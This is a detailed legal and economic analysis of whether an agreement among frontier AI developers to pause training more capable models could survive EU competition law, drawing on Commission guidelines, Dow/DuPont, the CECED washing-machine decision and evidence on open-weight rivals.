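In the example, two makers of vehicle components have 15% and 20% of the market and want to combine their research on a better version of one component. They have three other significant competitors. The component has a life cycle of three to five years, and a major manufacturer has released a new version or an upgrade in each of the last three years. The Commission thinks the venture is unlikely to eliminate competition in the existing market or in innovation.

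Frontier developers release new models more often than that, but the Commission was relying on the record of competitors outside the venture. If the developers who release the most models sign a pause, the industry's past release rate is weak evidence of what will happen once they stop.

### How many independent projects are enough?

The simplest way to assess the remaining competition is to count independent research projects. The Commission considers harm generally unlikely if a "sufficient number" of third parties have competing projects, and it has tried more than once to define that number.

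The block exemption for research agreements is a regulation that exempts a whole category of agreements, so firms need not prove the four conditions of Article 101(3) each time. In its March 2022 draft, the Commission proposed that an agreement between firms competing in innovation would qualify only if at least three other research efforts remained that were independent of the parties and comparable with theirs. Businesses objected that this test would be hard to apply, especially because companies often keep their research secret.

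The final version, Regulation 2023/1066, has no such test. If an agreement concerns entirely new products or early innovation efforts, the block exemption covers the research phase whatever the parties' market shares. For research that improves or replaces existing products, the exemption covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. But the Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that would substantially restrict innovation competition, for instance because there are few "comparable independent research and development projects" in the field. Whether there are enough competing projects is therefore now a matter of judgement rather than a fixed number. The burden of proof also shifted to the authority, which must show that the agreement restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions before withdrawing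 the exemption.

Under the European Commission's 2026 guidelines on technology licensing, an infringement is unlikely if there are at least four independent competing technologies besides the licensed one. A third party must control each of them, and customers must regard them as commercially viable substitutes. This threshold counts existing technologies, not attempts to develop new ones. For innovation, the Commission again asks only whether enough competing projects will remain.

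Developers can't rely on either route for a pause. The licensing test excludes hardcore restrictions, the most serious kinds, and an agreement to stop training is not a licence. The research exemption covers joint or paid-for research, which a pause doesn't involve. The numbers still indicate when the Commission is no longer concerned, but they don't mark the point where competition disappears. The Commission itself notes that a licence with fewer than four alternatives isn't automatically unlawful but needs a closer look.

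The number of competing innovators can be decisive when it is very low. The Commission gives the example of two companies that are each about 18 months from launching a new kind of electronic component, with nobody else working on a substitute. They agree to finish one prototype and abandon the other. Although this would bring the component to market sooner, the Commission thinks the agreement would probably be unlawful because customers would lose more from the lack of a competing product than they would gain from the earlier launch. It relies on the second condition, that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, so it does not have to decide whether competition has been eliminated. A pause would delay the product's launch, so the case for exempting it would start out weaker.

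### Dow/DuPont

The Commission's best-known decision on innovation is *Dow/DuPont* (2017), about a merger of two American chemical companies. The Commission found that the merger would reduce the development of new pesticides, according to the European Union's note.

It began by working out where the companies competed. For prices, it used national markets for finished pesticides. For research, it looked across the world, or at least the European Economic Area, at the whole industry and at "innovation spaces", each of which grouped certain crops with the pests that attack them. A space might cover a group of weeds in cereal fields. This approach makes sense because researchers looking for a new active ingredient have no product yet but know which pests they are targeting.

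Few companies were able to compete in innovation. Only five in the world did everything from discovering an active ingredient to testing, registering and selling the final product. Other firms did little or no research. The merged company would have faced just three fully integrated rivals, and fewer still in some innovation spaces.

The Commission found that Dow and DuPont had competing projects in several kinds of herbicide, insecticide and fungicide. A merged company would have had good reason to drop some of these expensive duplicates and less incentive to start new projects. The Commission also found specific evidence that the merged company would have cut its spending on new products.

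The Commission approved the merger on condition that the companies sold a large part of DuPont's global research organisation, along with other assets. This was meant to let the buyer, the American company FMC, become an independent global competitor in research. Selling only existing pesticides would have protected the customers who bought them but done little for the discovery of new pesticides.

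*Dow/DuPont* is a good model for defining markets and gathering evidence. It is a less reliable guide to the fourth condition of Article 101(3), that competition not be eliminated, because a merger is unlawful if it would significantly impede effective competition, which is a much lower threshold. The case shows that going from five innovators to four can harm competition, but it does not show that doing so eliminates it.

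A pause would be easier to analyse in one respect, because the developers would have written the cut in research into their agreement, whereas the Commission had to predict that Dow and DuPont would cut theirs. The EU courts have also held that an authority can find an infringement without evidence that innovation has already been harmed, because weaker competition is very likely to harm it.

### Do fewer rivals mean less innovation?

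Economists have disagreed for decades about whether market power helps or hinders innovation. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power are good at innovation because they can pay for research and keep the profits from it. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a better product than a newcomer does, because the new product mostly replaces the monopolist's own sales. If a monopolist earns €100 million from its old product and would earn €150 million from a new one, it gains €50 million by inventing the new one. A newcomer with no sales to lose could gain the full €150 million.

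In 2005, Philippe Aghion and colleagues used data on British companies to show that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that closely matched firms innovate to get ahead of each other, while firms that are far behind may give up if intense competition leaves them little to gain from catching up. The leading AI developers look much more like the closely matched firms.

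*Dow/DuPont* set off a more technical argument about mergers. Giulio Federico, Gregor Langus and Tommaso Valletti, economists who had worked for the Commission, published a model in 2017 in which a merged firm does less research. The firm takes into account that a success in one of its two laboratories would take sales from the other, so it puts less effort into each. Vincenzo Denicolò and Michele Polo answered in 2018 that the firm might do better to concentrate its research in one laboratory, which under some assumptions makes a discovery more likely.

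Lower research spending doesn't by itself prove that there will be less innovation. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) models firms with limited money that choose which research projects to fund, and competitors sometimes fund the same one. In this model, a merger can end the duplication and so raise the chance of an innovation, depending on the firms' budgets and the cost of borrowing. Whenever a merger raises that chance, total research spending stays level or falls.

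Some of the evidence on real mergers is less encouraging. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) cites a 2009 study by Carmine Ornaghi that found lower research productivity after pharmaceutical mergers. The 2022 paper also suggests that acquisitions might harm research because the new owner finds it hard to judge the acquired inventors' ideas, and because the inventors may leave or struggle to adapt.

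The argument that mergers can help innovation would give little support to developers defending a pause. Mergers may help by combining laboratories, ending duplication or providing more money for research. Developers that sign a pause do not combine their operations, and the agreement is meant to make them produce fewer advanced models.

The debate is more useful for predicting what the outsiders will do. On Arrow's reasoning, an outsider with few customers has much to gain by overtaking developers who have agreed to hold back. On the Commission's reasoning about Alstom, the same outsider might put less effort into innovation because it faces no competitive pressure. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how close the outsider already is to those developers and whether another rival is close behind it.

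### The new merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which replace those of 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). They contain the Commission's most recent thinking on how to assess innovation, though they don't govern agreements under Article 101.

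Germany and France had pushed for changes to EU merger rules, as reported in Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). The Commission will now give more weight to long-term gains from innovation and investment, but it can still block harmful mergers, according to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026). This has limited relevance to an AI pause, because the Commission has become more willing to accept less competition in exchange for more innovation, while a pause would reduce both. Jones Day's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* describes the draft that the Commission published in April as mostly a restatement of existing practice.

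The guidelines also introduce an "Innovation Shield" for mergers that involve research projects or innovative start-ups and raise no real concern. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU's Draft Merger Guidelines and the "Innovation Shield"* quotes the draft's rule for a merger between a company with a research project and a company already active in that market. Their market share must not exceed 40%, and, again, at least three other firms must have independent research projects with similar competitive potential. The figures in the adopted text may differ.

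The Commission's draft shield was not meant for large AI developers. Freshfields (2026), a law firm that responded to the consultation, pointed out that parts of it were unavailable to the largest firms in a market and to "gatekeepers", the big platforms regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are gatekeepers.

Another part of the draft is more relevant to a pause. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* explains that a merger could be harmful because it leads firms to cancel, shrink, delay or redirect investment projects, even if their products don't overlap. This treats investment as something firms compete on. By the same reasoning, an authority could look at the training runs that developers cancelled or postponed without having to guess how good the resulting models would have been.

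### Which measures suit frontier developers

Patents and citations are the least suitable measures of innovation in AI. The leading developers protect much of their work by keeping it secret, and a patent application normally stays unpublished for 18 months, during which a developer may release several models. Counting academic papers has a similar problem, because a company's ranking can rise or fall with how much it chooses to publish, even if its research hasn't changed.

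Training compute is a much better measure. It is the main input to a frontier model, it has a standard unit, and an authority can compare it across companies. A developer's total research compute over a year is more informative than its largest single run, because much of the work consists of smaller experiments. But an authority that looked only at compute could underestimate an outsider with more efficient methods. If one developer trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and another gets the same result with 10^27, the second is just as strong a rival with half the compute.

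R&D spending overlaps with compute but is a less precise measure. A company's accounts may combine the costs of developing models and running them for customers, and a conglomerate's research budget includes many things besides AI. Chip prices also affect R&D spending.

The Commission used the number of research staff to help assess Alstom, and that number would help here too. An authority could also look at what the teams specialise in, particularly whether an outsider has people who have run a large training project. But headcount is becoming less reliable as AI takes over more of the work, because a small team with strong AI tools could be a more serious competitor than its size suggests.

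Release frequency shows whether a company can repeatedly turn research into products. An authority would have to separate new models from minor updates and renamed versions, and it would miss models that a developer had finished but not released. Capability tests address the first problem because they measure how much better each new model is. They also let an authority compare rivals by counting how many months after the leader each company reached the same score. However, tests become uninformative once every good model passes them, and developers can tune their models to do well on them.

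No single figure is enough to assess competition in innovation, so it is sensible to combine compute, which measures what goes into research, with capability tests, which measure what comes out. A developer with plenty of compute and poor results may be wasting compute. If a developer gets excellent results with little compute, it may be very efficient or it may be copying others.

The Commission can demand confidential figures from every developer, but the signatories have to assess their own agreement first, without access to those of developers outside it. Sharing their training plans with each other for this assessment could itself breach Article 101, so they would need an independent expert to collect the figures and report only totals.

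### An example with seven developers

Suppose seven companies develop frontier models. Four of them, A to D, agree that for twelve months they won't train anything better than the best model any of them now has. These are invented figures for the day they sign.

| Developer | Signs? | Share of sales | Share of research compute | Months behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 26% | 0 |
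| B | Yes | 24% | 22% | 1 |
| C | Yes | 14% | 20% | 2 |
| D | Yes | 7% | 8% | 5 |
| E | No | 12% | 14% | 3 |
| F | No | 8% | 7% | 6 |
| G | No | 5% | 3% | 14 |

All seven are trying to build a better general-purpose model for much the same customers, so their research counts as improving or replacing an existing product. Because the industry is so innovative, an authority would look at the competition to build the next model as well as the current market.

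The agreement reduces the number of independent projects to push beyond the current best model from seven to three. Three meets the threshold in the Commission's 2022 draft and in the draft merger guidelines, but the Commission's licensing guidelines set it at four. All of these tests also require the remaining rivals to be comparable or at least viable, and G, which is 14 months behind and has 3% of the compute, is hardly comparable with A.

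F is harder to classify. It is only six months behind with 7% of the compute, which could mean that it is unusually efficient or that it trains its models on answers from A's models, a common shortcut called distillation. If F relies on distillation, it depends on A's progress and will have trouble going further once A stops. There are therefore two comparable, independent projects if F does its own research, and one if it doesn't.

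The signatories have 75% of sales and 76% of the research compute. They can still use that compute to make current models cheaper or safer, or to study new methods, so the agreement won't stop three quarters of all innovation. But the three leaders have all stopped competing to build a more capable model.

The effect customers would notice depends on how fast the outsiders improve their models. If each continues at its present pace, E will match A's best model after three months and F after six, while G will not match it within the year. For the last nine months of the pause, customers could buy a better model from E than from any signatory, and for the last six they might have a choice between E and F. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because matching an existing result is easier than being the first to exceed it.

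If F is independent, and both E and F can get enough chips to serve new customers, the signatories have a respectable case. They can't eliminate innovation competition if two capable rivals are overtaking them and taking their customers. If F depends on A, their case looks much weaker, because E would have no close competitor and could slow down as soon as it was slightly ahead. The signatories have to prove they meet the fourth condition, so they would probably lose.

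The result depends on which four companies sign. If D, E, F and G signed and the three leaders didn't, the signatories would have only 32% of sales and 32% of research compute, and the companies with the three best models would continue to compete. That agreement would not come close to eliminating innovation competition, but it would also do very little to slow AI down.

Whether a pause eliminates competition can also change while it is in force. Under the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, an exemption lasts only as long as the agreement meets all four conditions of Article 101(3). The Commission makes an exception for steps that firms can't reverse. If firms abandon their own projects for a joint one while enough competitors remain, and can't revive the old projects, that decision stays lawful even if the competitors later fail.

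A pause is usually reversible, because the signatories keep their researchers and chips and can resume training. They therefore couldn't count on the exception for irreversible agreements, and if E, an outside rival, ran out of money in the fourth month, they would have to reassess the agreement at once. A careful lawyer would add a clause that ends the pause if too few outside rivals remain. That clause would work against an industry-wide slowdown, because it would take effect just as the outsiders were slowing down too.

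## Whether competition on price and quality is enough

Developers who signed a pause would stop competing to build a better model, but they could still undercut each other's prices and improve the products they already sell. The Commission has written two passages on whether such competition can satisfy the fourth condition, and they seem to support opposite answers.

### Two passages that seem to conflict

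The stricter passage is paragraph 110 of the European Commission's 2004 Guidelines, under which an agreement fails if it "eliminates competition in one of its most important expressions", particularly competition on price or in innovation and the development of new products. On this view, an agreement that ended competition in innovation would fail even if the parties still competed fiercely on price.

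The European Commission takes a more lenient view in section 9.4.4 of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, in the chapter on sustainability agreements. It accepts that an agreement covering an entire industry can still meet the fourth condition if the parties "continue to compete vigorously on at least one important parameter of competition". Its example is an agreement that ends competition on quality or variety but leaves firms free to set their prices, in an industry where price competition is also important.

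If every frontier developer signed an agreement that ended innovation but left prices alone, the agreement would fail under paragraph 110. It might pass under section 9.4.4 if the developers competed hard enough on price.

Keskin (2025), in a working paper on sustainability agreements, summarises the passage as requiring the parties to keep competing on at least one key aspect, such as price. That is close, but it omits the Commission's requirement that they compete "vigorously". If all the developers were free to cut their prices but none did so for a year, they would have trouble calling that vigorous competition.

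### What the Court said about price

The Commission based part of paragraph 110 on the Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment in *Metro v Commission* (1977), or *Metro I*. Metro, a cash-and-carry wholesaler, challenged an exemption that the Commission had given to SABA, a German maker of televisions and other home electronics. SABA sold only through approved dealers and had refused to approve Metro, which would not accept its conditions. Metro argued that the system shut out self-service wholesalers, who competed by charging less.

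The Court held in paragraph 21 that price competition is "so important that it can never be eliminated". But it added that price competition is not the only effective form of competition and need not always take priority.

Developers could argue that a pause leaves price competition intact, and that this is the one kind of competition the Court called indispensable. Their opponents could answer that if price is only one form of competition among several, its survival doesn't prove that competition as a whole has survived.

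The facts of the case would not help either side much. SABA had between 5% and 10% of the market, and the CJEU noted that it faced lively competition from other manufacturers. Its agreement was with its dealers, whereas a pause would bind direct rivals. The Court had no reason to consider what would happen if all the manufacturers stopped developing better televisions.

In paragraph 110 of the 2004 Guidelines, the Commission cites *Metro I* for its point about price but nothing for its point about innovation. It acknowledges elsewhere in the Guidelines that it is partly explaining its own policy on matters the courts have not dealt with. A court could therefore depart from paragraph 110 more easily on innovation than on price, although it would still have to answer the Commission's argument that rivalry drives innovation.

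### Can both passages be right?

The 2023 document suggests that the Commission still holds the view it took in 2004, although it may have changed its mind. In the sustainability chapter, the Commission refers readers to the 2004 Guidelines for detailed guidance on all four conditions, which would be odd if it had abandoned part of those Guidelines. In the research chapter, it still tells anyone applying the fourth condition to consider innovation.

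Another explanation is that the Commission wanted to be more generous to sustainability agreements, which often don't work unless nearly everyone joins. The Commission points out that if only two of ten washing machine makers gave up their most polluting models, customers could still buy such models from the other eight. A pause has the same problem. But Article 101(3) has no separate fourth condition for sustainability agreements, and the Commission can't create one in guidelines.

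A third approach treats the passages as answers to different questions. Section 9.4.4 explains that an agreement doesn't fail merely because the whole industry has joined, while paragraph 110 identifies the kinds of competition that have to survive. The examples in section 9.4.4 fit this reading well. Firms give up competition on quality or variety, one version of a product, or a polluting technology or ingredient, or they limit production for a time, but they never stop trying to invent something better. However, the phrase "at least one" would be an odd choice if the Commission thought that price competition and innovation competition both had to survive.

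Both passages refer to *important* kinds of competition, and which kinds are important varies between industries. Table salt manufacturers compete mostly on price, and an agreement to end research into better salt would hardly affect their customers. *Metro I* supports this industry-specific approach, because the Court accepted that the nature and intensity of competition can depend on the product and the structure of the market. The approach does little to help frontier developers, who release new models every few months and advertise each one as better than the last.

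A court would probably read the passages together and ask how much innovation matters in the industry. It might not treat either as a fixed rule, since under *Superleague* the closing of one form of competition is only one circumstance among several. So the loss of innovation competition would count heavily against a pause, but a court could still consider the competition that remained.

Developers could also avoid the conflict by arguing that a pause ends only one kind of innovation, the building of more capable models, and that they would still be inventing cheaper models and new products. If that is true, the pause might satisfy even paragraph 110.

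### Is AI safety a sustainability objective?

If section 9.4.4 applies only to sustainability agreements, developers would have to show that a pause is one. The Commission's list of sustainability objectives is open-ended, and includes upholding human rights, encouraging healthy diets and protecting animal welfare as well as reducing pollution and greenhouse gas emissions. The general idea is that people should be able to use today's resources without leaving future generations unable to meet their own needs. An AI catastrophe could leave future generations unable to meet those needs.

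The chapter's economic reasoning also applies to frontier AI. The European Commission is concerned about firms and consumers who don't take enough account of the harm their decisions do to others. A developer that trains a dangerous model is in this position, since most of the people it puts at risk are neither its shareholders nor its customers.

There are reasons to doubt that the Commission would accept the argument, though. Its definition is about the use of resources, which is not the main worry about frontier AI, and its list of objectives includes fostering innovation. It also treats agreements between firms as secondary to public policy and regulation. The chapter offers a safe harbour for sustainability standards, but an agreement that limits the parties' output of the products concerned can't count as one.

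Calling a pause a sustainability agreement may matter less than it seems, because Section 9.4.4 interprets Treaty wording that applies to every agreement. If competition survives among detergent makers because they still compete on price, it is hard to see why it would not survive among AI developers who do the same, whatever their aim. If Section 9.4.4 is instead a special concession to sustainability, the Commission might follow it, but a national court hearing a customer's claim would not have to. The label would help most with the Commission, which has promised informal guidance on novel sustainability questions.

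Where the sustainability chapter of the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines is inconsistent with Chapters 2 to 8, the parties may rely on whichever is more favourable to them. This rule doesn't cover the 2004 Guidelines, so developers can't use it to avoid paragraph 110 of those Guidelines.

### The washing machine agreement

In the closest precedent, washing machine manufacturers agreed in 1997, through their trade association CECED, to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. The European Commission exempted the agreement in a decision usually known as *CECED*, published in Spanish as *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000).

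The manufacturers who signed had about 90% of the market in the European Economic Area, and others who joined later raised this to 95%. They included Electrolux, with 17.9%, Bosch-Siemens, with 11.5%, and Whirlpool, with 10%. EU energy labels graded machines from A, the most efficient, to G. The parties agreed to drop categories E, F and G after 1997 and category D after 1999, except for a few types such as very small machines. They also adopted a common target for average efficiency.

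The agreement would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models available in 1995, or almost 63%. But the categories it would remove made up only 10% to 11% of the machines sold in 1997, although for some large manufacturers the proportion was more than a third. No party made only machines of this kind, so the agreement would not drive anyone out of the market.

The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object, because it limited the parties' freedom to make the machines they chose and gave customers less choice. Upgrading a machine would add about €6 to €60 to its production cost. But customers would recover this through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and the benefit to society would be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

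On the fourth condition, the European Commission relied first on the main distributors, who agreed that price, brand image and technical features could matter more to buyers than energy efficiency. Manufacturers could still sell all machines in categories A to C and some in category D. They could also compete on how they met the minimum standard, because there were many ways to meet it with technology available to all of them. About 90% of the market was outside the agreement's scope, and firms that had not signed could still make or import less efficient machines.

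Agence Europe's *Commission authorises agreement between European producers and importers of washing machines* (2000) reported that the exemption would last until the agreement expired on 31 December 2001. The Commission later cleared two similar agreements, on dishwashers and electric water heaters, which nearly all the European manufacturers had joined, according to Agence Europe's *Commission approves agreements to reduce energy consumption* (2001).

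A worked example in the European Commission's 2023 sustainability chapter closely resembles *CECED* but goes further. Virtually all washing machine producers agree to phase out the three least efficient of eight categories within two years. These models account for about 35% of sales, and people who used to buy them will have to pay at least €40 to €70 more. The Commission nevertheless thinks the agreement would probably qualify for an exemption, because it affects only the range of models and the producers can and do still compete on other things, such as price and innovation.

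| | *CECED* | 2023 example | Pause by every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of the parties | 90%, later 95% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| What customers lose | The least efficient existing machines | The least efficient existing machines | Models better than today's best |
| Share of current sales that disappears | 10–11% | About 35% | None |
| Research into better products | Continues | Continues | Stops for more capable models |

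The table gives developers some support, because a pause would cover about as much of the market as these agreements and would not take any existing product off sale. But the washing machine makers gave up their worst products and kept trying to improve their best ones, while developers who paused would keep their worst products and stop trying to improve their best. The AI equivalent of *CECED* would be an agreement to withdraw old models that are unusually easy to misuse.

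Developers can draw more support from the Commission's view in *CECED* that category A machines were unlikely to become more energy-efficient in the medium term, because manufacturers were close to the technical limits. The Commission still thought there would be enough competition, even though the best machines might hardly improve for some years on the feature that the agreement was about. However, no manufacturer had promised not to improve its machines. The Commission expected the agreement to push research beyond category A in the long run, and a manufacturer that found a way to make a more efficient machine would have had the market to itself for a while.

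### What AI developers compete on besides better models

**Price.** Businesses usually pay for AI models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The price of a given level of ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models that did as well on a standard knowledge test as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The cheapest such model cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

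Much of this came from new models that were smaller or more efficient, so the wording of the pause would affect how much of it continued. Developers who promised only not to exceed the best existing model could keep training cheaper models that matched it. If they promised to stop all large training runs, they would have to find most of their savings in better chips and software. Such savings are possible. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% without replacing it, and said it had found more efficient ways to run it. But when Anthropic cut the price of its largest model by two thirds that November, it did so by releasing a new model, Claude Opus 4.5.

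Consumer subscriptions are weaker evidence of price competition. OpenAI charged $20 a month for its first paid ChatGPT plan in February 2023, and it still had a plan at that price in December 2026. Subscribers gained a great deal over those years, but mostly through better models and new features. Developers trying to prove that they compete vigorously on price would have stronger evidence in their dealings with business customers.

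The 2026 evidence on products built on existing models is more encouraging for developers. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers on its $20 plan (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI had launched them in September for subscribers on more expensive plans, so they reached a much cheaper plan in about three months. Competitors include Meta's agent, Muse, and one from a start-up called Instinct.

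Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many people use Muse, and it doesn't cover Europe. Meta attracted these people even though its models aren't generally ranked among the strongest. That suggests many consumers care at least as much about what an agent can connect to, and how easily, as about having the best underlying model.

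An authority might object that agents and models are different products. If the relevant market were access to models, which software companies buy to build their own services, competition between Dots and Muse would not show that substantial competition remained in that market. The developers would need separate evidence for each market.

**Speed and reliability.** Developers also compete on how quickly their models respond, how seldom the service breaks down and how often the answers are right. The last of these is hard to separate from capability. Suppose an agent has to complete 100 steps, and any mistake ruins the task. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps, it will finish about 37% of its tasks (0.99^100), compared with about 90% if it makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps (0.999^100). A customer would call the second agent more reliable, but it can also do things that the first one can't.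 Developers would have to decide whether their pause allowed improvements of this kind. If it did, they would keep a valuable form of competition but lose some of the slowdown they wanted.

Developers can compete on privacy and safety without building better models. Customers may care whether a developer trains on their conversations, how long it keeps them and in which country. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice described access to personal data and its use as a significant parameter of competition in the digital economy. This competition should matter more as people give agents access to their email and bank accounts.

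Safety is similar where the customer bears the risk, because customers don't want an agent that buys the wrong thing or forwards a private message. In another of the Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended levels of fat. The Commission thinks competition on fat may increase, because some of them will try to offer the lowest level. Developers who gave outside evaluators access to their models and published the results might compete on safety in the same way. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The Commission makes the same point about green technology, which consumers may be unwilling to pay for even when society as a whole would benefit.

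An authority could ask the people who buy and resell the products how much each kind of competition matters to them, as the Commission did in *CECED*. A household choosing an agent may care most about price and convenience. A software company that changes supplier whenever a better coding model comes out would care more about the release of better models.

### Would this competition last without better models?

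One objection is that competition on price and quality depends on new models. Developers often cut the price of an old model because a new one makes it less attractive, and they build new products because a new model makes them possible. If no better model can follow, they might stop doing both.

The washing machine market that the Commission examined in *CECED* suggests that firms with similar products, spare capacity and powerful customers can compete hard on price even when the product isn't changing much. Most households already owned a machine, and people mainly bought a new one to replace it. Manufacturers were using at most about 75% of their capacity on average. The number of machines sold had held steady in recent years, but the value of sales had fallen considerably.

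A pause might create spare capacity in AI as well. If a developer used 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers, and a pause freed a third of the research chips, it could move 20% of its total to customers and serve 50% more of them. It would have a good reason to cut prices to fill the extra capacity, unless it already had more customers than it could serve, in which case it might take them on at the old price.

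The economics of collusion supports the opposite conclusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the Commission by Marc Ivaldi and colleagues, explains that innovation makes it harder for firms to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. A firm that expects to be overtaken soon has less to lose by undercutting its rivals now.

A simple version of the standard model shows how a pause could matter. Four equal developers keep their prices high and each earn π/4 a quarter, where π is their total profit. If one undercuts the others, it earns π for one quarter, after which they all cut their prices and nobody makes a profit. Let δ be the value today of €1 of profit next quarter. Keeping prices high is then worth (π/4)/(1 − δ) to each developer, which is at least as much as the π from undercutting only if δ is 0.75 or more.

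Suppose that each quarter a new AI model disrupts the arrangement with probability q. Future profits are then less certain, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ. If δ is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the result is 0.63, which is below 0.75, so undercutting is more profitable than keeping prices high. If a pause reduces q to zero, the result is 0.9 and prices can stay high. The numbers are invented and the calculation leaves out a lot, including competitors that haven't signed the agreement, but it shows that developers could stop competing on price without ever discussing it.

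They would also have more opportunities to discuss it, since they would have to check that everyone was keeping to the pause. An independent expert could check for them, as in *CECED*, where the manufacturers saw only totals for the previous year.

Competition through new products would probably last longer than competition on price. Companies usually take a while to work out what a new model is good for, and a pause would give them time to catch up. But they would eventually find that customers want things existing models can't do. At that point their products would start to look alike, and a start-up whose idea needed a better model would have to wait for one.

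The objection seems right about a long pause but exaggerated for a short one. In either case, developers would need evidence that they compete when nobody has a new model to sell. The best evidence would be price cuts on unchanged models and customers who switched supplier because of price, privacy or a better product. An authority could collect the same evidence during the pause. If prices stopped falling while the cost of running the models continued to drop, it would have good grounds to say that the remaining competition was not vigorous.

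Even good evidence of this kind might not satisfy paragraph 110 if every frontier developer had signed, because nobody would be left to compete to develop the next model. But paragraph 110 is about competition in the market, which non-signatories can also supply. If a capable developer stayed outside the agreement and kept working on better models, competition in innovation would continue, and the signatories' rivalry on price and products would add to it.

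## Rivals that stay outside the agreement

Each capable developer that stays outside a pause makes the agreement easier to exempt under Article 101(3), but also less effective, because that developer may build the models the signatories want to delay.

### Two washing machine makers out of ten

Rivals that stay outside an agreement can limit both its benefits and its harm to competition. The European Commission illustrates this in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines with an example of ten washing machine makers. An agreement between only two of them would do little to reduce pollution, because the other eight could go on selling polluting machines. The Commission adds in a footnote that the agreement can't do much harm to competition either, "for essentially the same reasons". A customer who buys from one of the eight instead avoids the restriction and undoes part of the benefit.

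Washing machine makers can deal with outside rivals by bringing nearly all of them into the agreement, because the members still compete on price and innovation. This is harder for AI developers who agree to pause, because a pause limits their competition on innovation.

The conflict is also sharper for AI. Pollution adds up, so even a few manufacturers can remove some of it, but the danger from frontier models comes mainly from the most capable ones. The time a pause gains therefore depends on the fastest developer outside it. Suppose the signatories would have built a dangerous model in March, and the fastest outsider is three months behind them. If the signatories stop and the outsider continues at the same pace, it will build that model in June, so the pause gains three months even if the signatories keep to it for two years.

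The fourth condition, by contrast, depends on all the outsiders that customers could turn to. Recruiting a slow developer removes a competitor without gaining any time. Recruiting the fastest one does gain time, but it may bring a maverick into the agreement.

Strong outsiders also make an agreement unstable. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that increasingly agree they may need to slow down, though none can risk doing so alone. An outsider strong enough to satisfy a court that competition remains would be taking customers from the signatories, who might then leave the agreement to win them back.

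### How far behind the outsiders are

Many of the rivals most likely to stay outside the agreement publish open-weight models. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each major open-weight release since May 2024, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as well on an index of test results to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. It was 64 days for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026.

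These figures slightly understate how far the outsiders lag, because a model falls further behind every day until its successor appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on the index, against 368 for the best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka also warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap in research could be longer than the gap in products.

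Kimi K3.1 Pro looked even closer when Moonshot first offered it on 23 October. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a different index, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top proprietary models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models probably explain most of the change, although Artificial Analysis also revises the tests in that index. If the American leaders had paused in October, Kimi might still be three points behind. Signatories could fairly argue that a ranking made while they are racing understates how strong outsiders would be during a pause.

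Moonshot isn't the only Chinese developer near the frontier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists recent models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among those that Kimi overtook. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing the weights, and said it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. An authority would want independent test results before relying much on that claim.

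A short lag is also weaker evidence that an outsider can compete if the outsider achieved it by distillation, because it may not last once the leaders stop. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. In a statement quoted by Willison, Amodei has since called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", while saying that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

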